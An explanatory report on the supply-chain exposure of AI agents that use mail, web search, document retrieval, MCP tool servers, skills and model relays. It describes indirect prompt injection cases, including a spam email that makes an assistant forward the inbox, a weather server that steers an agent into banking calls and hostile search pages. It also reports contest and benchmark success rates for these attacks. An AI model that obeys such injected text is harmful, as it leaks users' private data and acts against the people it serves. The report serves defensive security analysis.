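# Supply-chain exposure of AI agents that rely on mail, search, retrieval and outside APIs

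## What an AI agent connects to, and whom it has to trust

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, software tools carry it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. The tools let the model do more than produce text, such as search a mailbox, look up a customer or send a reply. For most of that work, the agent depends on connected services, which are run by somebody else and which the agent reads from, writes to or runs through. Those services have their own suppliers. Supply-chain exposure is the risk that any of these outside parties does harm through the connection, either out of malice or because an intruder has taken it over.

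The subject joins two older ones. Security engineers have worried for decades about software supply chains, in which an attacker tampers with a component that many programs install. More recently they have had to deal with attacks that consist of nothing but text, placed where a language model will read it. Agents take in both code and text from outsiders, often within the same minute. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an association of AI developers, puts access to private data on a level with misdirected actions as a security concern, and ties it to the widening set of APIs and outside data sources that agents draw on. (An API, or application programming interface, is the means by which one program makes requests of another.)

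### One request, step by step

An AI office assistant might have five connections: a mailbox, a web search API, an index of the firm's documents, an API to its customer records, and a language model reached through a relay. A haulage company writes to ask about renewing its contract and mentions that it now trades under a new name. The sales manager asks the assistant to check the name, find last year's terms and send a reply.

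Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, divide an agent into a model, a system prompt that sets out the agent's role, a set of tools with plain-language descriptions, and conventional code that carries messages between them. In the office assistant, that code joins the system prompt, the manager's request and the tool descriptions into one long input for the model. The input goes first to the model relay, a service that forwards requests and answers between the agent and the model provider. Much of the literature calls it a "router". Developers adopt relays to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and have a fallback when a provider fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026).

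Encryption normally prevents anyone between two endpoints from reading their web traffic, but a relay is itself an endpoint. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the relay ends the encrypted session with the agent, checks the caller's credential, picks an account with a model provider from a pool, attaches that account's key, and forwards the request over a second encrypted session. Between the two sessions, the whole exchange is in plain text inside the relay.

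The model's answer comes back along the same path as a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. In this case, the call is for a mailbox search for the customer's name. The assistant's code reads the call and runs the search, so the model never accesses the mailbox directly.

To run the search, that code contacts a tool server, a program that offers tools to an agent. Tool servers usually work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which its documentation defines as an open-source standard for connecting AI applications to external systems. The AI developer Anthropic introduced MCP in late 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's programming kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase within the year. When the assistant connects, the server sends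 a list of its tools with a name and a description for each, and the model reads these descriptions as part of its input.

The tool server also needs an access token, a credential that lets one service act on a user's account at another. Services often issue these tokens through the OAuth standard after the user approves a consent screen. The 2025 Model Context Protocol specification likewise describes authorization as letting a client make requests to a restricted server on behalf of the resource owner. The manager never has to hand over a password, but a token generally works for whoever holds it.

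The search returns the haulage company's message and perhaps others that mention the firm. Anyone who knows the address can write to this mailbox, so some of these messages may come from strangers. The assistant adds them all to the model's input and sends the whole input through the relay again, as it will after every later step. The relay's operator can therefore read any mail the assistant reads, even though nobody granted the operator access to the mailbox.

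The assistant gets last year's terms from the document index by retrieval, which means fetching passages from a document store and placing them in the model's input. As Dehghantanha (2026) explains in *SoK*, software converts the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then searches the index for passages with nearby embeddings and adds the best matches to the model's input. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) counts the embedding model, the vector database and the retrieval API as separate layers. Different companies can run these layers, though the office may think of them as one service. If the office signed up only with the database company, and that company buys its embeddings elsewhere, the embedding supplier is a transitive dependency, meaning that the office relies on it only through another supplier.

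The customer-records API supplies contact names, prices and notes, and the notes may include words that customers typed into a web form. The agent checks the new company name with a web search. The query tells the search company which customer the office is looking into, and the results bring in text from website owners who may not know the office exists.

Before writing, the assistant loads a skill for renewal letters. A skill is a reusable package of written instructions, often with scripts, for one kind of task. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the typical package as containing a central instruction file named SKILL.md, installation scripts, auxiliary code, configuration files and a list of other software the skill needs. The model then writes the reply and makes a last tool call, and the tool server sends the mail.

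According to Sequeira and Iqbal, the model infers its steps while it runs, from the user's prompt and the information it encounters along the way. No developer wrote this sequence in advance, and a different email might have produced a different one.

### Trust boundaries and reach

A trust boundary separates what an operator controls and can vouch for from what it must take on trust. Sequeira and Iqbal draw it tool by tool, so it can divide a single application rather than surround the office's own machines. In a mail client, they class the tools that fetch contacts and drafts as trusted, since the client manages that data itself, and the tools that read messages and attachments as untrusted, since outsiders write the contents.

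Dehghantanha lists the components whose failure would undermine the security of the whole system. They include the model's weights and system prompt, the software that executes tool calls, the storage of secrets, and the pipeline that indexes a firm's private documents. In the case of the office assistant, a model provider runs the weights and outside companies run much of the index, so the office cannot inspect some of these components.

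A party's reach is everything it could read, change or send if it turned hostile. The table lists the reach of each party involved in the renewal request. It does not yet account for what the model might do with the text it reads.

| Party | What it could read | What it could change or send |
|---|---|---|
| Relay operator | Every input to the model and every answer, including tool results | Inputs on the way out, answers and tool calls on the way back |
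| Model provider | The same inputs and answers | The answers and tool calls themselves |
| Supplier of the mail tool server | Mail that passes through the server, and the access token | Anything the token permits, plus the tool descriptions |
| Mail provider | The whole mailbox | Any message, incoming or outgoing |
| Senders of mail | Nothing | The text of their own messages |
| Companies behind the document index | Queries and stored passages | Which passages come back, and their wording |
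| Anyone who can add a document | Nothing beyond their normal access | The text of that document |
| Customer-records vendor | All records, and the assistant's queries | Any record |
| Customers filling in a form | Nothing | The text of their own entries |
| Search company | Search queries | Which results appear, and their summaries |
| Owners of web pages | At most, the visit | The text of their pages |
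| Author of the skill | Whatever its scripts can open | The instructions and the scripts |

The office chose five connections, which brought in at least twelve kinds of party. Several of these, such as the senders of mail and the owners of web pages, have almost no access of their own, but they can use the agent's access. If the office were running an ordinary program, it could reasonably ignore them.

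### Four routes of entry

Compromise can enter through the content a service returns, the code it supplies, the credentials it holds, or the traffic it carries.

Outsiders can exploit an agent's access by placing instructions in content it reads. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the model follows those instructions as if its user had given them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists documents, web pages, emails, code repositories and tool results as possible carriers. The attack is called indirect because the agent encounters the hostile text during a legitimate task for an honest user, instead of receiving it from a user who types it in.

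In the office, an outsider could carry out such an attack by sending a message that mentions the haulage company and includes a passage asking any AI system that reads it for customer data. The assistant's search picks up the message and adds its text to the same input as the manager's request. The model then produces a tool call that serves the outsider, and the assistant's code runs it with the office's own valid token. The attack requires no leaked password or software bug in the usual sense.

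Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that everything a model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text it processes, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) observes that an attacker can alter a single document in an index and wait for an ordinary user's question to bring it up. Researchers usually report how well such attacks work as an attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attacker's goal was reached, given the access that the test assumes. A test that begins with the hostile passage already in the model's input therefore leaves out the difficulty of getting it there.

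Hostile content can also do damage without containing instructions. A false page about the company's new name could lead the assistant to address the reply to an impostor, even though it handled the information it had correctly. Defences against injection often don't cover such attacks. Sequeira and Iqbal limit theirs to unauthorized tool calls and exclude attacks that only make the agent summarize an email wrongly or pass on a fraudulent link.

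Code is the more familiar route of attack. A tool server or a skill's script runs with whatever permissions the office has given it, and the Model Context Protocol specification warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution". It says applications should obtain the user's consent before invoking any tool, but that the protocol cannot enforce this. *Securing the AI Agent* points out that an attacker can corrupt a skill before publication or slip a change into a later update. Even a skill with no executable code can redirect an agent, because the model reads the skill's instruction file as trusted guidance.

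An attacker with stolen credentials can bypass the agent. Suppose the company hosting the mail tool server keeps the office's access token on its own systems. A thief who breaks into those systems can use the token to read the mailbox directly. A token scoped to reading a single folder gives the thief much less than one that permits reading, sending and deleting everything. Dehghantanha says over-broad tokens are the typical precondition for attacks through APIs and cloud services. A stolen account can also help an attacker reach the agent through content, because instructions sent from a colleague's real address look legitimate to the agent, and probably to the people who check on it.

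The operator of a relay can read and change the traffic that passes through it. The relay receives this traffic as plain text because its job requires it, whereas ordinary network equipment handles encrypted data and would have to break the encryption first. Xie and colleagues note that the agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. If the provider signed each response, the agent could detect the change, but Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Agent Is Mine* that no model provider enforces cryptographic integrity between the client and the model.

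Proposed defences tend to guard one of these routes and assume the others are secure. Sequeira and Iqbal, who defend against hostile content, assume that the tool code is honest and that content reaches the agent untampered. Xie and colleagues, who defend against hostile relays, assume an honest provider and an honest model. These are reasonable limits for a research project, but an office that installed only the defence against relays would still deliver a hostile email to its model.

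### Mail as entrance, store and exit

Most of the assistant's connections play one main part in an attack, but mail can play all of them. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, collect something valuable and send it out. People usually create this combination by connecting several services, but a mailbox with permission to read and send provides all three by itself.

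Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot. A spam message contains an injected instruction to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Email-Bot processes the message because its job is to summarize new mail, and it can carry out the instruction because it has access to the inbox and a tool for sending mail. The attack uses only the mail service, and each permission it relies on has a sensible purpose.

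Anyone who controls the mailbox, or can steer the agent reading it, may also gain access to services the office never connected to the agent. *Agentic Email*, an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, points out that many password resets go through email. Someone who can make the agent find and forward a reset message may be able to take over an account at a bank or a cloud provider.

Other connections can send data out even though they seem only to read it. Every web search sends text to an outside server, as does every request for a web page or an image. Willison considers the ways to leak data almost limitless once a tool can make web requests. Labels on individual tools are therefore a poor guide to danger. In March 2026, MCP's maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that the risk of an email search tool depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

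### What carries over from software supply chains

Much of this exposure predates AI agents. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) places the security of skills in a four-decade line of research that includes a study of attacks on three public code registries, covering 339 malicious packages. The usual precautions still apply to the code an agent installs. A bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of the components and services a system depends on, lets a firm quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. Pinning fixes a dependency to one exact version, so that it changes only when someone decides to change it. Publishers can also sign their packages so that buyers can detect tampering after release.

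Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has authority and is misdirected by someone who lacks it. Singh and colleagues put prompt injection in this category, along with long-standing web flaws such as SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a form runs as a database command. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after that attack. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately to the database, which keeps them apart. But models offer no separation that is as firm, and in October 2025 Meta called prompt injection an unsolved weakness in all large language models.

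The older precautions also assume that a component stays unchanged long enough for someone to examine it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that bills of materials, package signing and vulnerability databases are structurally incomplete for agents, because they miss parts that load at run time and behave differently from one run to the next. With MCP, for example, the agent learns which tools exist by querying the server at run time, which *MCP*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, identifies as the main difference from earlier tool interfaces. The office can pin the software versions on its own machines and still receive a new tool description from a remote server the next day.

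Tool descriptions affect what the agent plans to do. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) says a reviewer has to know both which component a firm has installed and what "semantic authority" it presents to the agent through its names, descriptions and parameters. A server can label a tool as read-only, but the Model Context Protocol maintainers say that an untrusted server's label can be false and the tool may delete the user's files anyway. *AgentFlow* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for agents that would also record which agents can invoke which tools, and which resources those tools can open.

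The largest change concerns services that supply no code. If an attacker took over the search company behind an ordinary price-comparison website, the site would show wrong prices, but its programmers would already have decided what it did next. With the office assistant, the text of a search result can change which records it opens, whom it writes to and what it attaches. Search results enter the model's input shortly before the assistant sends a letter in the firm's name, but a conventional supplier review would probably rate the search API as low risk because it installs nothing and holds no customer data.

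## Why each added service widens exposure

Reviewers who assess suppliers one at a time can approve all of them and still miss the risk created by the number of suppliers and the way the agent connects them. Much of that risk can be identified by reasoning alone, without examining real attacks.

### The chance that an attacker gets in somewhere

Suppose an agent uses n services, and an attacker has probability pᵢ of taking over service i in a given year. If the takeovers are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that every service stays sound is the product of the separate chances (1 − pᵢ). The chance that the attacker gets into at least one is what remains:

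1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If, for illustration, each service independently has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, with five services and 33.2% with twenty. With few services, this is close to the sum of the individual chances, but it falls further below that sum as services are added.

An office can also work backwards from the total risk it will tolerate. For a 5% chance of at least one takeover a year, five services can each have a risk of about 1%, but twenty can each have only about 0.26%. Karunanithi (2026), in *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability*, derives the general rule that the tolerable rate is roughly the overall target divided by the number of independent chances to fail.

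Some agents run under software that enforces a written policy for each tool, stating what the tool may read and where its output may go. Karunanithi simulated mistakes in these policies, rather than hostile services, using catalogs of tools in which 8% of the policies for confidential sources were wrong. The software blocked about 92% of attacks whatever the size of the catalog, so the blocking rate did not reveal that the share of catalogs with at least one open route for data theft rose from 22% at 10 tools to 99% at 200.

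### When services share a supplier

The office's mailbox, document index and customer records might all accept sign-ins through one identity provider, a company that verifies users' identities for other services. Someone who broke into the provider could then enter all three. A shared cloud host creates much the same risk, and in either case takeovers of the three services are no longer independent events.

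Suppose again that each of five services has a 2% risk of being taken over in a year, but that half of that risk comes from an identity provider they share. The chance of at least one takeover drops from 9.6% to 5.9%, because some of the takeovers now happen together. The chance of losing all five in the same year rises from about 3 in a billion to 1 in 100, so an office that assumed the risks were independent would underestimate it by a factor of about three million.

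That example also assumes the office counted the identity provider. If it judged each service on its own record and left the provider out, the provider is a sixth party. With the same 2% risk as the others, it raises the chance of at least one takeover to 11.4%.

Karunanithi measured this kind of clustering in tool policies. Fifteen language models each wrote policies for the same 19 sensitive tools, and a model that was too permissive with one tool tended to be too permissive with others. In a simulation that included this pattern, a 200-tool catalog with 60 confidential sources carried the same risk as about five independent decisions. By the same measure, the five services with a shared identity provider count as about three. Only 35% of the simulated catalogs had an open route, compared with 99% if decisions were independent, but a vulnerable catalog had 13.7 open sources on average instead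 of 4.8. Twelve of the fifteen models were small, and much of the clustering came from the gap between them and the three frontier models, so other policy writers could produce a quite different result.

Whether or not the services' risks are related, adding a service can't lower the chance that an attacker gets into at least one of them, as long as it leaves the risk at the others unchanged. A security product might reduce that risk. For example, a monitoring service might carry its own 2% risk but spot stolen credentials early enough to halve the risk at each of the other five. The chance of at least one takeover would then be 6.8%, below the 9.6% the office faced without it. However, the monitoring service would probably need wide access to do its work, and the formula doesn't account for how much each takeover exposes.

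### The confused deputy

An agent can carry damage from one service to another because it holds permissions for all of them and acts on text from all of them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the classic account of a program in this position, a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare in the 1970s. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there, and that directory also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler wrote over the bills.

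Hardy could not fault the code that wrote the debugging file. It was correct when the programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. Anyone trying to foresee the trouble would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

When an office connects customer records to its mail assistant, a stranger can use an email to reach customer data through the assistant, even though the mail tool itself hasn't changed. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) gives the example of a weather server and a banking server attached to the same assistant. The weather server cannot query the banking server, but it can send the assistant instructions to do so.

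Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes whoever presents it to write to that file. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use it, instead of its own authority, to write the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler.

This fix works for a compiler because its programmers know which line of code serves the user and which serves the company, whereas a language model works from a single stream of text. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is "inherently confusable", so they can only reduce the risk and the impact. The post repeats a rule from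 an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have only the access the office would give a stranger. That would be safe, but the assistant could not do most of the contract renewal.

Checking each tool call is less drastic. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer decide which tools an agent can see, but none checks by default whether a particular call and its values are permitted. In a test on a mock merchant account, LangChain's default code executed a call that redirected payouts to an attacker. A separate checking program refused the identical call because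 the attacker's account was missing from a list of approved accounts, which the model could not alter. Such a list suits payout accounts, which an operator knows in advance, but is much harder to write for the contents of an email.

### Counting the paths to theft

Willison's lethal trifecta describes one thing a confused deputy can do, which is to steal data. Any source of untrusted text can combine with any store of private data and any way out, so the number of possible paths is

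untrusted inputs × private stores × ways out

An agent with three sources of untrusted text, three stores of private data and three ways to send data out has 27 paths that combine one of each. Adding a fourth source of untrusted text creates nine more. Adding a service that can act as all three, such as a mailbox, instead raises each number to four and the total to 64, an increase of 37. Willison cites an attack on GitHub's tool server in which that server alone provided all three, because it could read issues filed by strangers, open private code repositories and publish what it found.

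*Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) notes that a source and a destination that are each benign alone can together transfer protected data. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a census of 1,360 tool servers, sorts their tools into roles such as source and destination.

If every service plays all three parts in the basic theft, n services give n³ paths, so doubling the services from ten to twenty raises the number of paths eightfold, from 1,000 to 8,000. *Trivial Trojans* calls the growth in exposure exponential, which overstates it. If the number of paths doubled with each new service, ten services would still give about 1,000, but twenty would give more than a million. Chains in which services pass instructions to one another could multiply faster than the cube, but the basic theft needs only three parts.

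The same multiplication applies to removals. Taking away one of the three ways out leaves 18 paths. If the office gives up one input, one store and one way out, eight paths remain, and a thief needs only one. If it instead gives up all three ways out, no paths remain. The same is true if it gives up every input or every store.

Karunanithi found a real case of nearly complete trimming. Three frontier models used a written policy on tools from four real servers to decide where restricted data could go, and made one error in 279 decisions. The catalog with that error stopped 92 of 93 attacks but was still open to the remaining one.

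Willison also argues that attackers will find whatever gap a filter leaves. He considers the agent's ability to send data out generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove, and says vendors usually did so when researchers reported flaws of this kind in commercial products. A user who combines tools from several suppliers has no vendor who can do this for them. The office may also struggle to tell whether any of its tools can send data out, since even tools that seem only to read can do so.

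The number of paths is a poor measure of danger unless it is zero, because every path counts equally, however risky it is. Eight paths that all require a person's approval could be safer than one that doesn't.

### The Rule of Two and its critics

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* allows an agent at most two of three properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. If the task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent.

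Meta describes three ways for the imaginary Email-Bot to comply. The bot can read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real data, or send only messages that go to trusted recipients or that a person has approved. An agent may also change configuration during a session. It could browse the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

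The rule has a precedent in browser engineering. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes guidance that the Chromium browser project added in 2019. The guidance tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

Meta's third property is wider than Willison's because it includes "changing state" as well as sending data out. An injected instruction to delete customer records needs only a source of untrusted text and a tool that can delete. An agent with three such sources and three such tools has nine of these shorter paths, and all nine remain after the office has blocked every way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, concedes that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes Meta's addition.

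Willison then objected that Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the power to change state, a pair that can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". The reply is consistent, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what counts as "sensitive". An office that classed its shared calendar as harmless could nominally satisfy the rule and still let a stranger cancel its meetings.

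Meta warns that the rule does not cover an agent's mistakes or false statements in its answers, and that a compliant design can fail when a user approves a warning without reading it. Both frameworks also focus on hostile content, but the operator of the office's relay could copy every email the assistant reads without injecting any instructions. Removing the assistant's ability to send mail would not prevent this.

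### Trust as reachability

A graph can cover hostile suppliers as well as hostile content. Each party is a point, and an arrow runs from one party to another wherever the first can change something the second acts on. A party can reach the agent through any chain of arrows that leads there, however long. Further arrows run from the agent to the stores and accounts it can change. After reviewing 197 works on multi-agent systems, Dehghantanha concludes that the security of these systems depends partly on what state and authority remain reachable.

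For example, an intruder at the company that hosts the embedding supplier's servers could alter the embeddings. That would change the passages that the document index returns, and therefore what the office's assistant writes to a customer. Nobody at the office chose the hosting company, and a list of the assistant's five connections would not include it.

The number of such parties can grow quickly. Suppose five services have three suppliers each, and each of those suppliers has three more. If no company appears twice, 65 parties can reach the agent. If each has a 2% chance of being taken over, the chance of at least one takeover is 73%. That figure overstates the danger to the office, since a break-in at a distant supplier may never spread to the services the office uses. If a takeover has a one-in-ten chance of spreading across each link, the chance that at least one of the office's five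 services is compromised is about 13%, not far above the 9.6% from those services alone. Distant suppliers may therefore account for most of the risk or add little to it, depending on how easily a compromise spreads.

Dropping a service reduces the office's exposure less when other services share its suppliers. If the office removes the document index, the agent no longer depends on the embedding company and its host, unless another supply chain connects them to it. But if the index and the mailbox use the same identity provider for sign-ins, the agent still depends on that provider.

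In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) uses such a graph to look for cut sets, which are groups of conditions whose removal breaks every route. The example is a hidden instruction that lies dormant in many agents and later triggers mass deletion. The instruction could arrive inside a widely distributed component, through shared memory that someone poisons later, or from another agent. Scanning components leaves the other two routes open, but a check outside the model that reliably blocks the deletion closes all three, because every route passes through it. Emptying one of the three classes in the trifecta works the same way.

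Arrows can also form loops, for example when one group of agents writes to a store that a second group reads, and the second group sends messages back. In an example with invented numbers, Matsuoka supposes that each compromised agent compromises, on average, 0.75 others within the first group and 0.45 within the second. An outbreak confined to either group would die out. But if each compromised agent in the first group also compromises 0.40 agents in the second, and each in the second compromises 0.55 in the first, the combined outbreak grows by about 9% per generation. Connecting two systems that each passed a review could therefore make them unsafe.

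### Whether fewer is safer

Moving everything to a single provider would not by itself reduce the amount of data the office can expect to lose. Suppose each provider has an illustrative 2% chance a year of losing all the data it holds. The expected annual loss is then 2% of the office's data, whether one provider holds all of it or five hold a fifth each. Splitting the data among five providers makes a loss in any given year more likely but usually smaller.

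| Arrangement (illustrative, 2% risk per provider) | Chance of some loss | Chance of total loss | Expected share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider holds everything | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Five hold a fifth each, fully separate | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion | 2% |
| Five hold a fifth each, half the risk from a shared supplier | 5.9% | 1% | 2% |
| Five hold a fifth each, half of takeovers spread to all through the agent | 9.6% | 4.9% | 5.9% |
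| Five hold a fifth each, every takeover spreads to all | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |

If the five providers are fully separate, the choice depends on which loss the firm fears more. A firm that could survive a partial leak but not a total one should split its data. A firm for which any breach brings the same investigation, legal notices and embarrassment may prefer one provider, because it would have fewer breaches. If the providers share a supplier, the expected loss stays the same, but losing everything at once becomes more likely.

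The last two rows matter most for agents. Splitting data limits the damage only if a thief in one part can't reach the rest, and the agent has access to every part. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) tested agents connected to between one and five tool servers, one of them hostile. The attack success rate was 47.8% when the hostile server was the only one and 78.3% when it was one of five. With five servers, the reported rate at which the attack spread to other servers' operations was 72.4%. Telling the model never to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks only from 61.3% to 47.2%. These tests began with a server already under the attacker's control, so they show how far a takeover spreads but not how often one happens. The results suggest that five services joined by one agent are closer to the bottom of the table than to its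 second row.

Consolidating services also reduces exposure less than removing them does. If the office disconnects one of five separate providers and gives its fifth of the data to no one else, the expected loss falls from 2% to 1.6% and the chance of some loss from 9.6% to 7.8%. If it gives that fifth to one of the remaining four, the chance of some loss still falls to 7.8%, but the expected loss stays at 2%. Reducing the total access that outsiders have therefore lowers risk much more reliably than reducing the number of companies that have it. The case for a single provider also assumes that its risk stays at 2%, but it might afford better security than five smaller firms or attract more determined attackers.

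### Unknown values of p and reach

This reasoning does not establish the real value of p. Any estimate must also state the period it covers. At 2% a year, for example, five independent services carry a 39.7% chance of at least one takeover over five years. The event that p describes also varies by party. For the mail provider, it is a break-in. Senders can already write to the office whenever they like, so for them p is the chance that someone sends a hostile message and the model obeys it.

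The rates measured in this literature do not show how likely a real attack is. On 114 real tools, Karunanithi found that models wrongly allowed restricted data out to the network in 11% to 13% of their decisions, but the study does not estimate whether an attacker would find and use the opening. Matsuoka declines to multiply published success rates into an overall probability because the studies use incompatible scales and environments. Evidence for each step of an attack does not establish that the whole attack has ever occurred, and as of early August 2026 Matsuoka had found no public record of a complete dormant-instruction attack.

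Reach seems easier to establish because an operator can read the list of permissions it has granted, though that list can be long and it changes. GitHub's official tool server offers more than 90 tools, some of which delete files or logs, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and most programs that connect to such servers give users no easy way to select a safe subset. Almost all of these programs also switch on new tools automatically when a server adds them, so an accurate table of the assistant's reach could be out of date within hours. The office may not even know the names of its suppliers' suppliers, which it would need to include them in the table.

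## Experiments with hostile mail, search results and documents

A stranger's email or web page can do harm through an agent only if a service stores or indexes it, the agent fetches it, the model accepts its contents, and a person or system acts on the result. Researchers can test these steps without breaking into any company, because the mail provider or search engine works normally and only the text it delivers is hostile. Most researchers place that text in or near the agent's input and measure the later steps, so their results depend heavily on where they place it.

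### Mail

Mail is the easiest route for attackers to start with, because they need only an address. Microsoft and academic partners ran a public contest on such attacks, LLMail-Inject, and Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues published the results in 2025. Contestants wrote messages to a fictional user whose assistant could read a mailbox and send mail. They won if the assistant, while handling an ordinary request from its user, sent a specific message to a specific address, both set by the organizers. In some rounds the assistant first had to retrieve the hostile email from among others, and every hostile email had to get past a defence, such as a classifier trained to spot injected instructions.

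The contest drew 839 participants, who submitted 208,095 unique attacks, or about 248 each. Few criminals would write that many emails to one victim by hand, but software can easily produce variants. Contestants also learned which steps each message had passed. A real attacker gets no such report from the victim, but anyone who can buy the same assistant can practice on their own copy. The contest's assistants ran on Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, which are small models from 2024. We can therefore learn little about assistants in use today from the attacks' success rates, though the evidence of how hard people will work at an attack is less dated.

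Few later tests allow for such persistence. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of agents and AI services that search the web. Of the 14 that evaluated a defence, almost none let the attacker study it and adapt.

An assistant asked to summarize mail on a topic reads only the messages its search returns, and an injected instruction rarely resembles the user's query. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues addressed this by splitting the hostile text into one fragment that gets the message retrieved and another that carries the instruction. Writing the first fragment took only ordinary paid access to the embedding model and cost as little as $0.21 per targeted query. In one test, a single such email led a group of agents running on GPT-4o to send out SSH keys (credentials for logging in to servers) in more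 than 80% of attempts. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and tests with web pages show that newer models are much better at ignoring plain instructions in what they read.

### One bad page among real results

*SAFESEARCH* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents by adding one unreliable page, written by a language model for each case, to five real Google results. The test therefore skips the step of getting the page into the search results. The user's question is always innocent. If the agent searches again, it gets only real results, so it has a chance to check what it read. The 300 cases are divided evenly among five risks: injected instructions, harmful output, bias, advertising and misinformation. An agent fails a case if its answer shows the bad consequence that the case targets.

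The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1-mini in the simplest setup, where software searches once for the user's exact words and gives the results to the model. The rate for the same model was 77.8% when it chose its own searches, and 57.4% inside a deep-research program, which splits a question into parts and searches repeatedly before writing a report. The rate was only 4.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 choosing its own searches, which Dong and colleagues call the safest configuration.

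These percentages describe a selected set of pages. The researchers kept a case only if a baseline agent running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered safely without the added page and was fooled with it. This makes the test more sensitive by removing cases that could never fool anyone, but a 50% failure rate therefore does not imply that half of all bad pages on the web would succeed. Cases selected for fooling a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, produced consistently higher failure rates.

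Much of the protection in deep research seems to come from searching more. With a budget of nine searches, GPT-4.1-mini failed 74.3% of cases when it could stop early, and it often stopped too soon. When the researchers made it use all nine, it failed 36.7%.

When GPT-5 chose its own searches, it followed none of the injected instructions but still failed some cases with other kinds of bad content. Misinformation was the most effective of the five risks overall. Users would have had little warning, because the answers seemed about as useful with the bad page present as without it. For agents that chose their own searches, a grading model rated the apparent usefulness of the answers at an average of 92.2 out of 100 with the bad page and 91.4 without it.

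Dong and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini screen search results before an agent saw them. It caught 44.2% of the bad pages and roughly halved the attacks' success rate. But when the same model had to answer the question, it often repeated what such pages said, even with a warning in its prompt. Recognizing a bad source and declining to use it appear to be separate abilities.

### False evidence and newer models

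Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested 13 models, most of them released in 2026. They wrote 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and for each one invented a product or service for an attacker to promote. They tried six forms of attack on every question, for 264 cases per model. An attack replaced either the first or the first three of ten search results, and it succeeded if the agent recommended the invented product or service.

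Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The form of the attack affected success about as much as the model did.

| What the attacker planted | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a page's code | 0.3% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Factual claims hidden in a page's code | 2.4% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
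| A misleading summary in the search results | 1.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| A page from a fake institution | 14.2% | 0.0% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 2.3% | 72.7% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Hidden instructions, the classic form of indirect prompt injection, almost never worked. False evidence worked far more often, and it contains no commands for a filter to detect. An agent that reads the web has to let evidence change its answer, so its developers cannot train it to ignore evidence the way they train it to ignore instructions from strangers.

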